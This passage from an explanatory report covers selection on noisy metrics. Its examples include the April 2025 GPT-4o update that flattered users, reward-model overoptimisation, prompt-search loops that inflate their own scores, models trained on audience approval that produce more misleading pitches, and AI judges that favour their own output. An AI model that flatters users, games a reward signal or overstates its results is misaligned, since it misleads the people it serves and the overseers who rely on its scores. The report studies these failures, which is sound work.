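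The accepted candidates' average value rises without limit if the errors have light tails and value has a finite mean and no upper bound. Light tails here means that the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, falls to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

If the errors have heavy tails, the accepted candidates' average value can fall back to the average of all candidates, so that selection achieves nothing. This result has three conditions:

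- Value has a finite mean.
- The errors are "subexponential": for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two is usually responsible for nearly all of it.
- Value has a sufficiently lighter tail than error. For some p greater than one, the chance that value exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible compared with the chance that error exceeds t.

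Whether a very high score more likely reflects high value or large error depends on how quickly the probability of large errors falls. Suppose value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one, and a candidate scores 6 above average. If error has the same distribution, a value 3 above average with an error of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as an average value with an error of 6. If the probability density of large errors is instead inversely proportional to the fourth power of their size, the average value with an error of 6 is nearly six times as likely as the equal split. For a score 12 above average, an average value with an error of 12 is about four million times as likely as a value 6 above average with an error of 6.

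A simplified example shows what this means for the number of candidates. Suppose the metric is perfect except that one draft in a thousand has a tracking fault that inflates its score, and that faults are unrelated to merit. In one version, every fault adds ten standard deviations to the score. In the other, fault sizes vary so widely that the draft with the largest fault always wins. The table shows the winner's average intended value.

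| Candidates (N) | No faults | All faults the same size | Fault sizes differ enormously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.37 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 2.51 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 drafts, about ten contain a fault. If the faults are all the same size, the company chooses the best of those ten drafts, and the winner's value rises again as the number of faulty drafts grows. If the sizes vary hugely, the draft with the biggest fault wins, and its merit is average. But even with faults of equal size, the company does worse with 1,000 drafts than with 100. The light-tail theorem describes what eventually happens as selection gets ever harder, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular firm will gain from its next thousand candidates.

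The outcome depends on how heavy the error's tail is compared with the value's. Kwa and colleagues note that a firm can prevent the collapse by capping the score, but this can backfire when the true value itself is heavy-tailed. If a trading system's measured profit is capped, for instance, gains above the cap do not raise its score, so optimizing the score does not favor them.

They also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, AI systems that score text by how much people are expected to like it. The scores of ordinary AI-written text roughly followed a normal distribution, which suggests that the errors were light-tailed too. But they could not search all possible texts, so they may have missed extreme scores.

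### What independence rules out

Independence means that you can't learn anything about a candidate's value from its error. The meal-kit company's steep discount breaks this assumption because it increases both clicks and cancellations. In such cases, selecting on the metric can leave the firm with a below-average option. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law "weak" when over-optimising the metric is useless for the goal and "strong" when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. As selection on the metric becomes more extreme, the goal approaches its minimum.

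Harder selection can stop raising value even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value is normal with a standard deviation of one. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average have normal errors with a variance of four, and all others have no error. A score above 6 is then more than 100,000 times as likely to come from a candidate within that range as from a better one. They state that the winner's expected value falls to zero as selection gets harder. It actually approaches one standard deviation above the average, because candidates near the top of the range need slightly smaller errors to get the highest score. The example still supports their main point, since the winner's expected value stops rising.

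Kwa and colleagues consider it unlikely that error and value are independent in practice. Earlier experiments had found that optimising hard against reward models eventually lowers output quality, and the researchers attribute this to dependence between error and value.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, after users in an A/B test had responded well to it. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

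The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the new ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

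Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions that test skills such as mathematics, coding and chat. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly for harm by malicious users. In the A/B test, a small share of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for a launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance.

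OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, a step it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions alone justified holding back an update that had positive evaluations and A/B results. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as the wrong call.

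*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI selected the update. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and staff set up a channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI chose HH because of its metrics.

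OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. In the later account, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also promised to value hands-on testing more, consider a trial phase with volunteers, and announce even small updates with their known limitations.

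The evidence supports metric error much more strongly than sampling noise. OpenAI has not published the size of the A/B test or the measured gains, so luck may have contributed. But only a handful of versions reached that test, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test on even 0.1% of them would have included half a million people. Some evidence also suggests that training on user feedback substantially increased use of GPT-4o. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report in which a person who worked on the model describes the increase in daily users as "not a small, statistically significant bump, but like a 'wow' bump". This remark is about GPT-4o generally, not the A/B test of HH. Early versions trained heavily on user feedback showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

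According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a March version called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also counted among the overly sycophantic updates. A metric that rewards flattery would tend to favour the same trait in two successive updates, whereas sampling noise would not.

Experiments on other models support this explanation. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility. The study's 2025 preprint reports that sycophantic answers also increased users' trust, which gives developers an incentive to keep them. If people trust and prefer answers that serve them badly, a larger A/B test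 of their preferences would only have made OpenAI more confident in HH.

This diagnosis depends on what OpenAI wanted from the model. Before the launch, OpenAI's published guidelines for the model already said that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them", as Fortune reported during the rollback. If OpenAI had wanted only user approval, HH might have counted as a success, since some users valued GPT-4o's warmth. In early 2026, shortly before OpenAI was due to retire the model, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, or about 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose it every day.

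## When the generator learns from the scores

So far, the meal-kit company has written all its drafts before testing any of them. It could instead show the language model the results of the first test, ask for new versions of the winner, test those, and repeat. This is directed search, in which earlier scores guide what the generator proposes next. Each new round starts from the last winner, so the search can reach candidates that a fixed set would never contain. But if that winner scored well partly because of luck or metric error, the next round builds on the luck or error too.

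### Propose, score, keep if better, repeat

In the simplest kind of directed search, the generator proposes a change to the current version, the firm scores the changed version, and the firm keeps the change if the score went up. The process then repeats with whichever version the firm kept.

The risk depends on whether each round uses new data. An email test usually does, because the company sends each round to different people. But firms often score AI systems on the same set of examples in every round.

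Suppose the company's customer-service assistant answers 70% of questions correctly, both in general and on a fixed test set of 100. A language model proposes 20 edits to the assistant's instructions. None affects accuracy in general, which stays at 70%, but each is equally likely to raise or lower the test score by one point, and these effects add up when edits are combined. If the company scores each edit separately against the original and adopts the best one, it will measure 71%. If it tries the edits one after another and keeps each one that raises the score, it will keep about ten and measure about 80%.

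Both procedures score 20 candidates, but the loop overstates the result ten times as much. The 20 edits can form about a million combinations, and the company finds the luckiest one by deciding on each edit separately. If the luck of each edit is instead normal with a standard deviation of one point, the overstatement is 8.0 points for the loop and 1.9 for the fixed set. The overstatement grows as slowly as k(N) for a fixed set, but in a loop it can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, at least for a while.

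Using new questions in every round would not stop the company from accepting useless edits. But the current version would score about 70% again on each new set, so the company would notice that the recorded gains had not lasted.

Real improvements accumulate in the same way. If the one-point effects were genuine, the loop would gain ten points and the fixed set one.

### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

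Hu and Tang measured how much of a loop's progress is real. They fixed the hypotheses and design of their main study in writing before the first run. The study used Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types, and solving school mathematics problems. Each loop began with a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question."

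In each round, the model received its current instruction and four mistakes, and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The loop scored these on a fixed selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. The mistakes came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. After 20 rounds, Hu and Tang compared the final score with accuracy on 600 held-out items. The table shows averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The real gain is the change in held-out accuracy, and the overstatement is the final score minus held-out accuracy.

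| Task and model size | Real gain, 16 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question types, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| Question types, 7 billion | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| Bank messages, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| School mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256 items, which took 16 times as much scoring. The larger set also led to better instructions for sorting questions, but made no clear difference to the real gain on the other two tasks.

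The error grew over the rounds. With 16 items, the current version's overstatement exceeded the starting instruction's by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that. With 256 items, this gap rose from zero to 1.7 points.

In Hu and Tang's earlier, exploratory runs with 16 items, the bank-message loops lost 5.4 points of real accuracy on average, though there were only three runs and the loss was not statistically significant. It did not replicate in the main study, where the average change was −0.6 points, well within the range of chance, and four of the eight runs lost accuracy. Their scores on the selection set still rose by 12.5 points on average.

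The researchers also started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with an already competent instruction, which is closer to the situation of a firm refining an established product. With 16 items, the measured gains were 14.8 points on question types and 11.7 on bank messages, while real accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the measured gains were 6.0 and 3.6, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Although there was little left to improve, luck inflated the measured gains on the small selection set as much as before.

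### Lock-in

The overstatement in these loops grew more slowly after the first few rounds, and Hu and Tang suggest a cause they call "lock-in". A candidate's measured gain is its score minus the current version's score, so any good luck in the current version's score lowers the measured gain of every candidate. Suppose the current version has a true accuracy of 70% but scores 80%. A new version that has a true accuracy of 75% and scores 75% will look five points worse, and the loop will reject it. This could not happen in the example of the 20 edits, because each edited version inherited all the luck of the one before, but a complete rewrite inherits less of it.

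Some runs recorded a held-out score for every candidate. In these runs, the share of candidates that beat the current version on the selection set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in rounds 11 to 20, while the share that beat it on held-out items fell only from 50% to 16%. Most of the late held-out gains were smaller than 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out measurement, so the gap may not mean that many meaningful improvements were missed. The share of candidates with larger held-out gains fell from 32% to 2.3%, almost as fast as the share that beat the current version on the selection set. Hu and Tang therefore treat lock-in as a possible mechanism and do not claim to have isolated it.

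Lock-in may even help, because most new versions after the first round were harmful and a loop that rejects nearly everything avoids a lot of that damage. In one small comparison, drawing a new selection set every round raised the number of accepted changes from 16 to 33 over three runs, but the final real gain was lower, at 14.4 points against 21.3. Three runs on one task are too few to establish whether lock-in helps.

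### Why stricter acceptance rules did not help

A firm might try to guard against lucky candidates by demanding stronger evidence before it accepts a change. Hu and Tang tested three ways of doing this. The first is a significance test that uses only the items on which two versions differ. The second chooses the best candidate on half the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half. The third is a Bayesian threshold based on how good new versions had been in pilot runs.

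Cautious rules did better for single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, always keeping the higher scorer lowered real accuracy by an average of 0.47 points per decision, and the Bayesian threshold did 0.77 points better than that. But over whole runs with 16 items, the threshold finished 2.1 points behind always keeping the higher scorer, and the two-halves rule finished 1.6 points behind, though both differences could be due to chance. The significance test lost 7.4 points on question types with the smaller model and 12.3 with the larger one.

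Strict rules avoid bad changes mainly by accepting fewer changes, but much of a loop's real gain comes from its first few changes. In eight runs of the smaller model on question types, the significance test accepted two changes and the simple rule accepted 22. Lock-in may also already limit how many changes the simple rule accepts. A significance test's guarantee no longer holds when the firm applies the test to the best of four candidates, on items that earlier rounds have already used.

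### Audits of other search tools

Hu and Tang also examined two published tools for improving AI instructions. GEPA directs its search by revising instructions based on their failures, while MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. With 16 scoring items, GEPA's own scores implied a gain of 18.8 points on bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2. On question types, the implied gain was 38.8 and the real gain was 19.2. With 256 items, the implied and real gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers published results from separate test sets, so this finding applies to the scores the tool uses internally, not to its published performance.

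These results allow a rough comparison between directed search and a fixed set. With 16 items, GEPA's overstatement was 1.1 to 1.4 times what the normal model predicts for a fixed set of the same size, and 1.5 to 1.9 times in longer runs. MIPROv2's overstatement was below the prediction on both tasks. This pattern is consistent with a directed search accumulating luck, though the tools also differ in other ways. The small scoring set also had an advantage. In the longer runs from a one-sentence start, it let GEPA find 91 candidates on the budget that produced nine with the larger set, and the real gains were about the same.

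Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned instructions for 11 models on mathematics and law questions. The winner's own score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. When the tuning method was random search, relying on that score led to the wrong conclusion about whether tuning had helped in 52 of 88 cases. But the reference value is the performance of a rule that spreads its choice almost evenly over the shortlist, giving a candidate that scores ten points higher only about 11% more weight. Part of the difference is therefore the real advantage of choosing the best candidate. When the researchers repeatedly chose a winner on half the items and scored it on the other half, the overstatement was only 0.7 to 0.9 points, which could still reverse a close decision.

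In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), Wang, Zhu and colleagues studied searches that revise an AI agent's harness, meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model. An AI revised the harness using 45 command-line tasks, and the researchers chose the version that performed best on ten others. On 34 held-out tasks, the average success rate of three models was 63.2% before and after the revisions. One task accounts for almost three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small gain.

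They also compared ways of spending the same budget on all 89 tasks when the models had no answer checks. Making five attempts and letting the model choose among them raised success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while revising the harness lowered it to 67.4%.

Directed search did much better on unfamiliar computer games. Across 25 games, agents that could revise their harness while playing averaged 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Agents that had the same number of actions but could refine only their play averaged 43.3 and 21.1, respectively. The games gave detailed feedback and left plenty of room for improvement, and the harness changes had to work only on the game being played.

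### Keeping a test set honest

The most direct protection is to set aside data that the loop never uses. Hu and Tang set aside 64 items and scored only two instructions on them, the starting one and the current one after 19 rounds. That took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses to score candidates. It removed the average bias from the measured gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so a firm that needs to detect gains of a few points would have to set aside several hundred items.

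Testing on held-out data works as long as the result does not influence further search. Once a firm revises its system in response to the held-out score, the held-out data becomes another selection set. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to use the same held-out data many times. The firm develops candidates on one dataset and submits each to a program that scores it on both that dataset and the held-out data. If the two scores roughly agree, the program returns the score from the first dataset, which the firm already has. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added.

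The method borrows from differential privacy, a set of techniques that limit what published results reveal about any single record. It works because the loop can exploit chance patterns in the held-out data only to the extent that the answers reveal them. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) discusses related guarantees that limit how much the results reveal about the dataset.

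The protection eventually runs out. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set, so ten times as much data allows about a hundred times as many. The paper proposes a stricter procedure that returns only a yes or no for each hypothesis. Methods like these suit a firm with thousands of held-out examples better than one with 16.

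### Selecting against a learned score

None of these precautions removes metric error. When a trained model does the scoring, directed search can lead the generator towards whatever that model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this at OpenAI. They needed a known true value, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. It judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those judgements. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models in two ways:

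- **Best-of-n sampling:** the language model writes n answers and the researchers select the one that scores highest, as with a fixed set of candidates.
- **Reinforcement learning:** the language model learns from the scores and changes the answers it writes, which is a directed search.

Both methods raised the gold score at first and later lowered it. To describe this, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root,

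best-of-n gain = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning gain = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d grows very slowly with n. The researchers chose the formula containing α and β from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If it peaked at about 150 answers, for example, it would return to zero at about 24 million under the formula. A firm choosing from a fixed set would rarely have that many. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the last one ended, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

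At the same measured score, though, the two methods gave fairly similar gold scores, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Learning from the scores was therefore not clearly more harmful for a given measured improvement, but it can more easily go past that peak.

In the normal model with independent errors, true value never falls as the measured score rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors did not fit those assumptions or another form of Goodhart's law also applied. Their gold standard was a model, so the experiment is better evidence of the general pattern than of how soon real people would notice a decline.

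*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with newer models to test how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. As M increased from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable gain rose roughly with √(ln M). On that curve, going from 300,000 to about 1.2 billion comparisons would add as much as going from 600 to 300,000 did. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

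Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a firm allows should grow with ln M. If the firm allows less, it misses real gains, and if it allows more, it risks optimising the score's errors. They liken the process to choosing among normal draws using noisy comparisons, which closely resembles choosing among the emails.

A score can also guide a search badly even when it is accurate on past examples. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested AI judges of writing, comparing those that reason before answering with those that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed comparisons, but models trained on their scores usually turned out worse. Larger judges gave better results. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold standard was another model.

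### Training on simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what models learn when they compete for an audience. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

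The researchers tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per task and used GPT-4o to flag misleading content. The table shows the results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the same model before training, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and type of content flagged | Model | Gain (points) | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
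| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's summary gives more dramatic figures, such as a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing and a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, but these are relative increases from low starting rates. The 14.0% rise is a change from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. The summary also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, although the first result came from Llama and the second from Qwen with the other version of the training.

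A rough calculation that treats the messages as independent suggests chance could explain any one of the sales or election increases. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is too large to explain that way. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell while its engagement rose, so competing for attention did not always make the models less truthful. The main comparison is with untrained models. Adding a comparison with a model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from the training itself.

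Simulated audiences may like different things from real ones. El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the simulated result, but El and Zou reported no such test for votes or social media. Participants also only said which description would make them more likely to buy. One trained model's pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A real customer could discover the mistake and return the case, but the training score would not reflect that.

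## When the generator and the evaluator share errors

Firms with too little live traffic to test every draft often score candidates in cheaper ways. They can use an AI judge, a language model that rates candidates or picks the better of two. They can show candidates to simulated customers, which are language models instructed to respond as particular people would. Or they can use an outcome model, which predicts results from past data, as Meta's offline model did for advertisements. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, puts the cost of one AI evaluation of a web page test at about two cents.

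All these evaluators make errors, and asking the same evaluator again removes only the random ones. The errors that remain do the most damage when the generator tends to produce whatever the evaluator overrates. This can easily happen when both are language models that learned from similar text.

### Errors that cancel and errors that decide the winner

If an AI judge scores every email too high or too low by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so only errors that differ between emails affect which one the firm chooses.

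Suppose the judge measures merit perfectly, except that it overrates emails containing the words "last chance" so much that one of them always wins. The words have no effect on customers. The best of 100 drafts is on average 2.51 standard deviations better than the average draft. If the generator puts "last chance" in ten of them, the judge picks the best of those ten, which is on average only 1.54 standard deviations better. If the generator puts the words in all 100, the judge overrates them all equally and picks the best one. But the company will also compare that draft with its current email, which a copywriter wrote without those words, and the judge will overrate the new one.

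Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Wrong answers chosen at random would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

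The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Each model used as the key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had missed. A firm that uses a strong model to check a cheaper generator may therefore miss the errors they share.

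### How much a panel of judges helps

Averaging several judges reduces the errors that differ between judges but not the errors they share. Suppose each of m judges has the same error variance across candidates, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of c. The variance of their average error is made up of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m². As a share of one judge's error variance, this comes to

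error variance left = c + (1 − c)/m

With c = 0.6, ten judges leave 64% of the variance, and even an unlimited number would leave 60%. Ten judges with independent errors would leave only 10%.

The table shows how this affects the choice among 100 drafts when one judge's errors vary as much as the drafts' true values. The results are in standard deviations of true value, measured from the average draft.

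| Judges | Error variance left | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Ten, correlation 0.6 | 64% | 1.96 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited, correlation 0.6 | 60% | 1.98 | 1.19 |
| Ten, independent | 10% | 2.39 | 0.24 |

A perfect evaluator would find a draft worth 2.51. Ten correlated judges get only a quarter of the way there from one judge's 1.77.

A correlation of 0.6 is plausible for some tasks. When Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, the errors of models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. But they measured errors against human ratings, so any mistake in a human rating counted as an error by every model and raised the correlation.

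Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already classified each pair, and Kohli treated the majority's answer as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Under the formula, nine such judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of similar accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

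The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best model using the same items, so luck may have helped it slightly. A firm without human answers would not know which model to pick. Using only one model from each company did not make the panel more independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six independent judges on these tasks.

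### AI judges and real A/B tests

Dooskin tested whether an AI judge could predict the winners of 330 real A/B tests of web pages. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, saw screenshots of both versions and voted 16 to 20 times on each test. The new version had won about 76% of the tests, so a judge that always chose it would look accurate without any skill. Dooskin used Cohen's kappa to correct for this, a measure of agreement that is zero for chance-level agreement and one for perfect agreement. The judge's kappa was 0.14 overall. On tests with a statistically significant winner it was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval that included zero. A model that cost 2.8 times as much did no better.

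When the judge could abstain unless at least 80% of its votes went to one version, it made predictions on 49% of the tests, and its kappa on those with a significant winner rose to 0.31. But this was the best result among four thresholds, so it is subject to the optimizer's curse. Dooskin then tried a stricter rule, requiring unanimous votes, on 109 tests not used to set the rule. The judge made 33 predictions and got 25 right, while always choosing the new version would have got 31 right. Its kappa was −0.10, though 33 predictions are too few to be conclusive. Dooskin's company, Squoosh, sells this kind of evaluation, so the unfavorable results it published are more credible than the favorable ones.

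The judge was very consistent even when it was wrong. In two separate runs, its unanimous predictions matched on all 31 tests where they overlapped. The kappa between two models was 0.74, but the kappa between each model and the real results was only about 0.2. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one judge contain about as much information as two independent votes.

People had the same problem when fifteen practitioners with experience of A/B testing predicted the winners of 50 tests. They agreed moderately with one another (kappa 0.53), but their predictions matched the real results no better than chance (kappa −0.03). Dooskin's explanation is that experts and language models have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about what makes a good web page. If the generator has absorbed it too, it will write pages that experts and language models approve of, whether or not customers do.

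### Self-preference

An AI judge may also favour text it wrote itself. If the judge wrote all the meal-kit company's drafts, the bias raises all their scores and may have little effect on their ranking. The bias matters more when those drafts compete with a copywriter's or the current email.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks from its own work. A judge that favours its own output may therefore choose it over better human work. But a judge may also pick its own inferior answer because it can't tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes separating these explanations by comparing how often a judge picks its own inferior answer with how often it picks an equally poor answer from another model. Only the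 difference counts as self-preference.

Studies with such controls have found mixed results. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names is unlikely to help much.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had judges score selections instead of written text, which removed writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Emails do have a writing style, so the medical study is the closer comparison for the meal-kit company. Hiding the author's name is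 easy but may not be enough. Switching to another company's model may not be enough either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured models that behave like them.

### Simulated customers

Simulated customers act as a panel of judges. If one language model plays all of them, as in El and Zou's experiment, their errors are likely to be highly correlated. Adding more simulated customers makes the result look more precise without removing the errors they share.

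*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real consumers with "digital twins", which are simulations of individual people. The twins' judgements of fairness were close to the real consumers' on average but varied less. The twins were also much more accurate than people about the definitions of fees. An email with a confusing delivery charge could therefore do well with simulated customers and badly with real ones.

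Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, worked out when simulated customers can replace real ones. The three researchers, who work at Spotify, show that the simulated click rates don't have to be realistic. A firm can take past tests that have both real and simulated results and fit a calibration function, which predicts the real outcome from the simulated one and other known characteristics. It then applies this function to simulated results for both versions in a new test and takes the difference. On average this gives the right answer under two conditions:

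- **Surrogacy:** once the firm knows the simulated outcome and the other characteristics, knowing which version a customer saw would not improve its prediction of the real outcome. A discount that attracts real customers in a way the simulation misses would violate this.
- **Comparability:** simulated and real outcomes are related in the same way in the new test as in the past ones, and the past tests cover similar cases.

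A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. In a simple linear version of the method, this randomness shrinks the estimated effect by the factor

R = a²/(a² + b²/K)

where a² is the variance of the model's average answers, b² is the variance of its repeated answers to one question, and K is the number of answers averaged. This has the same form as the shrinkage factor h. Averaging more answers brings R closer to one, but it does not correct errors in the model's average answer.

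The researchers tried the method on 417 headline tests that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, each comparing a headline that was a question with one that was not. Readers clicked on the questions less often, by an average of 0.116 percentage points. GPT-4o mini predicted each headline's click rate ten times, and its average predictions gave a difference of 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. A linear calibration raised this to 48%, and two more flexible methods raised it to 62% and 68%. The flexible methods still left a difference, but it could be due to chance, which is all the paper means when it says they close the gap.

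As a further check, Persson and colleagues calibrated on the earlier tests and applied the result to the later ones. Click rates had changed over time, but the error in the estimated effect was at most 0.013 points, partly because much of the change affected both kinds of headline equally and cancelled out.

These results are less encouraging for choosing a single winner, because they describe the average effect of question headlines over 417 tests. Errors that cancel over hundreds of tests can still determine which headline wins one of them. The calibration also needed real clicks from other tests on the same site. Past tests can show that surrogacy fails but cannot prove that it will hold for a new kind of offer, so simulated tests are least reliable for novel ideas, where they would be most useful. If the company wants to predict lasting profit, it must also assume that real clicks predict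 profit.

### Outcome models and the policies fitted to them

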